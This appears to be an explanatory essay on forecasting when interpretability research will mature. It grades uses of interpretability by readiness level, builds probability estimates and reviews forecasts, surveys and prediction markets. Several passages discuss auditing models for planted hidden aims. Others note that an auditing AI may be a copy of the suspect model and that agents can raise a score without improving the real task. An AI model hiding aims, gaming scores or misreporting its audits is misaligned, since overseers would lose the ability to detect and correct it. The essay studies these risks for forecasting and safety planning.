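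*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) extends readiness scales with a grade for the people who will use a military AI system, covering their training, the clarity of its outputs and whether they trust it to the right degree. *RAIL* (2026) presents a program that classifies readiness levels for AI automatically. These scales grade AI systems, but a forecaster judging interpretability needs to grade the tools for understanding those systems.

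### Grades for four uses

El-Khoury and Kenley describe a readiness level as the maturity of a technology for a particular use, so the table grades four uses of interpretability separately, as of December 2026. The grades are unofficial editorial judgements. They use NASA's levels, but substitute results on unfamiliar or realistic tasks for analytical predictions, which the field lacks. The table also rates how difficult it will be to bring each tool into routine use from its current state. These ratings use Mankins's scale because Bilbro's nine levels would suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

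| Use | Readiness level | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding readable features in a production model | 6 | II | Researchers have done it on full-size models |
| Monitoring one known behaviour | 5 | II | Linear probes work on unfamiliar test prompts |
| Auditing for unknown aims | 3 | IV | Tools can find planted aims, but nobody has confirmed natural cases to test them on |
| Explaining a whole model | 2 | V | Nobody has a method for getting from the parts to the whole |

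NASA describes level 6 software as a prototype that works on full-scale, realistic problems. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet met that standard in 2024, if the goal is only to give researchers leads to check by other means. Incomplete coverage does little harm to that goal. Natural language autoencoders also supplied leads during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. That could justify level 7, but it was one audit, by a company testing its own tool. The remaining work is mainly to lower the cost and repeat the process for each new model, so the difficulty is II.

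The grade for monitoring applies to linear probes. Google DeepMind tested probes on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, which is a fair imitation of real conditions, and its linear probe passed almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder probes did worse and would get level 4 at most. A demonstration on a full-size production model would raise linear probes to level 6. Level 7 requires live traffic, where attackers adapt to the monitor and even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who check them. A company that already runs a successful probe on its users' traffic could claim at least level 7, but only for the behaviour that the probe detects.

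Auditing for unknown aims is harder to grade. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder traced a planted aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which might suggest level 4 because it resembles laboratory validation. But NASA also requires a definition of the relevant environment at that level, and researchers can't define one without knowing what a naturally arising hidden aim looks like. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes outperforming black-box methods at finding flaws as a current research frontier. Black-box methods look only at a model's inputs and outputs, and one was still the best tool on AuditBench in 2026.

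Auditing has difficulty IV rather than V because several approaches have partly succeeded and an audit doesn't need a complete account of the model. A sceptic could reasonably choose V on the grounds that nobody knows how to test a tool for finding aims that no one has ever confirmed.

To bring the last use to level 3, someone would have to demonstrate its critical function, combining many findings about parts into an account that predicts what a whole model does. OpenAI's circuits explain only single tasks in small, specially trained models, and Bushnaq and colleagues' list of a small model's parts does not yet explain how the model works. The difficulty is V because two of the necessary steps, separating real connections from accidental ones and putting the parts together, have no established method.

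Supporters of the engineering claim would dispute the difficulty rating more than the readiness level. Cammarata thinks most neurons are already readable and expects AI agents to do much of the remaining work, so he might rate the difficulty III or IV. He could still accept readiness level 2, since nobody has yet explained a whole model that way. The two sides would then disagree only about how hard the remaining work is, which readiness levels don't measure.

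### Why one grade for interpretability misleads

The four levels average 4, the level of a component that works in the laboratory, but none of the four uses is at that level. A manager who looked up level 4 in Dubos and colleagues' data would plan for a delay of about 78%. That is probably too pessimistic for monitoring, and it makes no sense for explaining a whole model, because nobody has a credible schedule to add it to.

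Taking the lowest level, as Lavin and colleagues do, gives 2. That would be right for a safety plan that depends on all four uses, but a company that applied it to the whole field might neglect a probe it could use soon. Taking the highest level gives 6. This is the most dangerous choice because a developer could truthfully say that interpretability works on full-size models, and a regulator could take this to mean that audits for hidden aims are nearly ready.

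A single grade also misrepresents the rate of progress. Finding readable features was at about level 4 when Anthropic announced its results in October 2023, because the method worked on a small model in the laboratory. By May 2024 it had reached level 6. Explaining a whole model was at level 2 in 2023 and still is. Someone tracking a single grade for the field, based on the most visible results, would have seen two levels of progress in seven months and might have expected a full explanation of a model by about 2026.

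## Put a probability on the claim

Someone deciding whether a safety plan can rely on interpretability in 2028 needs a probability, because a readiness level has no date and a difficulty rating of IV or V is too coarse. A forecaster can estimate that probability in six steps: write a question that a stranger could resolve, choose a reference class, split the claim into conditions, allow for other methods, adjust for who is making the claim, and list the news that would change the estimate.

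### A question that a stranger could resolve

A stranger checking a forecast has only its wording and the public record to go on. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study of old predictions by the research funder Open Philanthropy, gives examples of forecasts that can and can't be checked this way. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be compared with the true figure, which was about 370. A 1964 forecast said that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

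Many questions about interpretability are like the one about the weather. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, they can bet on how much of GPT-2 researchers have explained (Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*). The model counts as solved once the research community generally accepts that most of its computations are "sufficiently understood", but a stranger couldn't tell when that has happened.

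Exact rules can also test something other than the intended claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, with small print that included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might have covered being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) counted a problem as soon as a public list showed any existing work on it. The list showed work on 12 problems when the market opened in July 2023, and the market resolved at 14%, or 28 problems, but that figure doesn't show how many of them had been solved.

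A forecaster should check whether a worthless result could satisfy the forecast's wording, and whether a real success could fail to satisfy it. If no wording is good enough, naming a judge in advance is better than waiting for a consensus.

### A reference class

The eight historical cases can't supply a starting probability, because they are four known successes and four known failures. Larger collections of forecasts are more useful. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 predictions about events at least ten years ahead, from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

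By this standard, 37% of the technology predictions succeeded. Across all subjects, predictions that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert judgement 16%. But nearly all the expert predictions came from one 1964 study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general. Predictions also counted as failures if the event came too early, so the figures are somewhat too low for estimating whether something will happen by a certain date.

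Other studies give broadly similar results. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects did worse than predictions about the technology itself, so forecasts that interpretability will make AI safe deserve extra caution.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel reviewed 100 forecasts from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, possibly because the price and speed of computers followed steady trends for decades. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found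 that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. A claim about interpretability therefore belongs with other claims that lack a measured trend reaching the goal, whatever their subject, rather than with the computing forecasts.

These percentages are not probabilities that a particular claim is true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were whether the sun would rise. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study but found it hard to learn much from it, partly because the original forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. About 15–40% is a defensible starting range for an ambitious technical goal with a target date, but a forecaster should be ready to move outside it.

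### The conditions, multiplied

The next step is to estimate the same probability from the inside. For a method to reach its goal by a given date, four conditions must hold:

P = P(L) × P(K | L) × P(M | L, K) × P(S | L, K, M)

L means that no proven limit stands in the way, K that the principles are known, M that success can be measured, and S that the work reaches the necessary scale in time. The vertical bar means "given", so each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Imagine a fairly hopeful forecaster who is judging whether tools based on dictionaries will reliably expose hidden aims by some agreed date. The forecaster's values might be

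0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135

The first three factors multiply to 0.27, the probability that only engineering remains. The last factor, 0.5, is the probability that the engineers then finish in time. Together they give a 13.5% chance that this method reaches the goal by the date. Someone certain that only engineering remains would still put that chance at 50% if they kept the same last factor.

Splitting the claim also shows where people disagree. A sceptic who accepts every value except the second, and sets that one at 0.2, gets 0.045 overall. The sceptic and the person who made the original estimate can then argue about whether anyone knows what a hidden aim looks like inside a model, instead of how optimistic to be in general.

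Even supporters of full understanding disagree about the third factor. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI concedes that the field has no watertight definition of its goal, but denies that this holds it back. He writes that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers can make progress on weaker tests for years before they run out of tests. He compares this with AI, which advanced rapidly although nobody could define general intelligence. One reader replied that a human can't hold all the detail of a model in mind, so full understanding is probably unattainable. Gao has a good case that researchers can measure progress. But a deadline also needs an agreed point at which they have succeeded, and ever stricter tests don't supply one.

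Multiplying probabilities can make an estimate too low. Someone who splits a claim into eight conditions and gives each a generous-looking 0.8 ends up with 0.17. The usual mistake is to judge each condition separately instead of assuming the earlier ones hold. For instance, if researchers knew what hidden aims look like inside a model, they would probably also be closer to a good test for them, so M should be higher given K than alone. When the product is far below the reference-class rate, the forecaster should check for this error before trusting the product.

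### Other methods

Reading neurons directly, translating activations into English or some idea that nobody has had yet might reach the same goal. Suppose these other routes together have a probability of 0.2. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.135) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.31

They are unlikely to be independent, because every route needs a way to tell true explanations from false ones. Suppose that researchers agree on such a measure with probability 0.5, and that nothing works without it. If they do agree on one, dictionaries succeed with probability 0.27 and the other routes with probability 0.4, which leaves the separate totals at 0.135 and 0.2. The combined chance becomes

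0.5 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

In the extreme case, dictionaries succeed only where another method would also have succeeded, and the total probability is 0.2. So the second route adds between 0.065 and 0.17, depending on how much the two routes' successes overlap.

Other methods raise the chance of reaching the goal, but not the chance that the 2023 claim was true.

### Who is speaking

Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. His company's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but a forecaster should ask how likely he would be to make this prediction if it were false. If a founder in his position has a 0.9 probability of making it if it is true and 0.7 if it is false, hearing it multiplies the odds that it is true by only about 1.3.

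Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. When Bricken and colleagues presented their new method in 2023, they also named a fundamental barrier that it would not remove, and they had little to gain from saying so. Sceptics have interests too, such as a rival method or a reputation for seeing through hype.

A forecaster's expertise justifies a smaller adjustment to the probability than people usually make. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, both experts on risks such as AI and pandemics and "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on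 the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts are still the best source on what a method can do today, but the dates they predict need the same checks as anyone else's.

### News that would change the number

A forecaster should write down in advance which events would matter and by how much, because after the event almost any result can seem to confirm what one already believed. Suppose the estimate is 0.28 and the event is that, by the end of 2027, a tool that reads activations finds most of the planted aims in a blind test run by outsiders. The forecaster thinks this has a probability of 0.6 if the goal will be reached on time and 0.2 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a success is

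(0.28 × 0.6) / (0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 × 0.2) ≈ 0.54

If 2027 ends without such a result, the same rule gives

(0.28 × 0.4) / (0.28 × 0.4 + 0.72 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

The probability of the good news is 0.31, so the average of 0.54 and 0.16, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting estimate of 0.28. The two should match, because a forecaster who expects every likely piece of news to raise the estimate should have raised it already.

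Some events that sound important barely change the estimate. Another laboratory might cut its basic research because the approach is failing or because its staff are busy investigating incidents, so the cut is almost as likely whether the claim is true or false. A larger dictionary with a better reconstruction score is also weak evidence, since researchers would expect one whether or not dictionaries can expose hidden aims.

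### Three questions for the end of 2028

The following questions cover three different uses. The ranges are editorial judgements as of December 2026.

| Question | Threshold by 31 December 2028 | Judge | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do dictionaries cover a production model? | Dictionaries replace the activations of every layer at once, with at most 1,000 active features per layer on each token, and the model predicts text as well as one trained with 90% of its compute | An outside group that repeats the measurement | 1–3% |
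| Do blind audits find hidden aims? | Among 100 models, 50 of them with planted aims, auditors who can read activations flag at least 45 of the 50 and at most 2 of the rest, and find at least 5 more than a team with the same budget but no such access | The body that trained the models and holds the answers, which must not have built the tools | 10–20% |
| Does a published safety case depend on interpretability? | The developer of a leading model publishes a safety case that names evidence from inside the model as necessary for at least one of its conclusions | Two outside reviewers, named before publication | 25–45% |

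The coverage question is the hardest. When the reconstruction from OpenAI's dictionary replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. Larger dictionaries also seem to approach an error floor. Two years is a short time to solve these problems, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved effort elsewhere. The probability isn't zero, because a new kind of dictionary could remove the floor and AI agents could speed up the search for one. The limit on active features prevents someone from passing immediately by calling the model's own neurons a dictionary and keeping nearly all of them.

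The range for the audit question also comes from multiplying probabilities. The probability that a suitable test takes place is perhaps 0.5 to 0.7, since someone must train 100 models and keep the answers secret. If it does, the probability that auditors reach the two error rates is 0.4 to 0.5. If they reach them, the probability that they also beat the team without access by the required margin is 0.5 to 0.6. The product is between 0.10 and 0.21.

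Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes an encouraging exercise in which a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" looked for it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. On AuditBench, however, the best tool did not use the target model's internals. The error rates here are looser than the 99% and 1% in the earlier version of the claim, because a test with 50 models of each kind can't reliably tell 99% from 95%. Since all the aims are planted, a success would not show whether the same tools find aims that arise naturally.

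A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The third question has the highest range because it requires no new science, only a developer who trusts the evidence enough to depend on it in public. Anthropic already used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Amodei expects such tests to become a key part of how the company tests and deploys its most capable models. The range stays below 50% because the evidence must be "necessary", and a careful developer will usually support each conclusion with several kinds of evidence so that it still holds if one fails. Some developers may also not publish their safety cases. A yes would show that a company relied on interpretability, but the company could be mistaken to do so.

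### What others have forecast

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that, on its current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. By this he meant a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

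The 2027 date is a target, and people set targets partly to motivate a team, so missing it would be weak evidence about Amodei's judgement. It would also be hard to tell whether the target had been met, because "most" requires a list of problems to count against, and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. The longer forecast is a prediction, but it doesn't include a probability. If betting strongly means 80%, and success requires all of four independent, equally likely conditions, each needs a probability of about 95%.

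Amodei's own essay suggests that at least one condition was weaker than that in 2025, because a measure was missing. He argued against laws that would make companies run such check-ups, since the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He could reply that ten years is long enough to develop a measure, and that his bet allowed for any method, not just dictionaries. His essay also quantified the gap, with over 30 million features found in a medium-sized model and perhaps a billion or more concepts in even a small one.

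AI researchers in general were less hopeful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 of them between 5 and 24 October 2023. It opened on the day Anthropic announced that engineering was the next obstacle. The survey included a question on whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process".

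| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 36%. For 2043, the median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. That test is easier because only some systems have to pass it, not typical ones, so the respondents did not expect fast progress. But models that learned to report their reasoning honestly would pass both tests without anyone reading their activations, so 36% is not an estimate of the chance that interpretability tools will succeed.

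The survey also shows how much such answers depend on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. A forecaster can guard against this by answering in both forms and reconciling the results.

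In May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might contain. The probabilities added up to 3.74, meaning he expected about four to happen, and three did: people judged features to be coherent, the researchers edited some hand-picked features, and they showed one useful type of task. The seven that didn't happen included beating a standard fine-tuning method and repairing a flaw that was absent from the training data. Prediction markets on interpretability are mostly small, but Manifold had one on whether at least eight of the ten would be done within a year, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, which resolved to no. Casper's forecast was good because he separated demonstrations from useful results and expected many more demonstrations.

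Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...* is a much larger market, with 802 traders. They are betting on whether we will understand a useful internal pattern of a kind unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, or in effect, whether interpretability has taught anyone something new about thinking. The price was 26% when 789 people had traded and later fell to 11%, as expected when a deadline approaches without a clear success. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky decides the outcome by his own judgement, so traders are forecasting his opinion as well as the science. He sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

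Traders are more optimistic about revenue. In Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability in 2028*, 16 traders put about 64% on at least $10 million. Both estimates could be right, since a company can earn that much from tools that help customers a little.

### If AI does the research

All these estimates could be too low if AI systems take over much of the research. Forecasters have underestimated AI before. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%, to the AI advances that later occurred, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. AI has since settled famous open questions. In October 2026, for example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude had discovered.

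Cheap labour mainly helps with scale. AI agents can label neurons, train audit models and run experiments around the clock. Africa estimated in the spring of 2026 that, on moderate assumptions, AI would handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027. That would be enough to hand over open-ended experimental work, but not a full cycle of research. Scale also requires compute. By one estimate, finding very rare features would take about 10,000 times today's compute for one layer, and extra researchers would reduce that only if they found a better method.

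They might well find one. Suppose AI-run research raises the scale factor from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance for the other routes from 0.2 to 0.35. If every route still needs an agreed measure, and the chance of one stays at 0.5, the combined probability rises from 0.28 to

0.5 × (1 − 0.514 × 0.3) ≈ 0.42

No amount of further labour can lift it above 0.5 unless it also makes the measure more likely.

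Interpretability differs from the mathematical problems in how results can be checked. A theorem has an exact statement, and mathematicians or a computer can check the proof however the AI found it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. For a proof, evaluating the research itself is enough. If nobody can check an explanation of a model directly, people must trust the AI that wrote it, and in an audit that AI may be a copy of the model under suspicion.

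AI could still help to create a measure. Agents could train thousands of models with known aims, propose tests and discard the tests that fail. A probability of 0.5 might then be too low. But researchers would still have to decide whether success on planted aims is good evidence about natural ones. Agents also make it easier to improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure, because they can try thousands of variations until one scores well.

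The models under study will improve too. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most AI capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most safety research. If so, interpretability researchers could work faster every year and still fall further behind the newest models.

### Common errors

Forecasters and laboratories can let the goal shift without noticing. The sign is that they announce success in words the original question didn't contain. If a company declared in 2027 that its tools detect most problems in a test set it had built itself, that could be a real achievement, but it would not be what "most model problems" seemed to mean in 2025. Comparing each new result with the original wording makes the change visible.

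Another error is to mistake a proxy score for the goal. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. In small samples, the figure rises to roughly 97% if one counts only strong activations and asks whether the mixtures are arbitrary. He warns against optimising such a score directly. If a proxy keeps improving while results on the real task stay flat, it has probably stopped working. This happened when newer sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better but hardly improved at detecting concepts.

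Dates can slip in a regular way, and a forecaster can use the rate. Suppose a project is always said to be R years from completion, and that its expected date moves back by s years for every year that passes. If s stays the same and is below 1, the true remaining time is

R / (1 − s)

A project that is three years away and slips by six months a year will take six years. If it slips by a year or more every year, it isn't getting closer to finishing, and its next announced date is no evidence that it will finish.

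Finally, people ask for one probability for interpretability as a whole, just as they ask for one readiness level. An answer of 15% would fit the question about blind audits, but it would be at least five times too high for full coverage by dictionaries and too low for use in a safety case.
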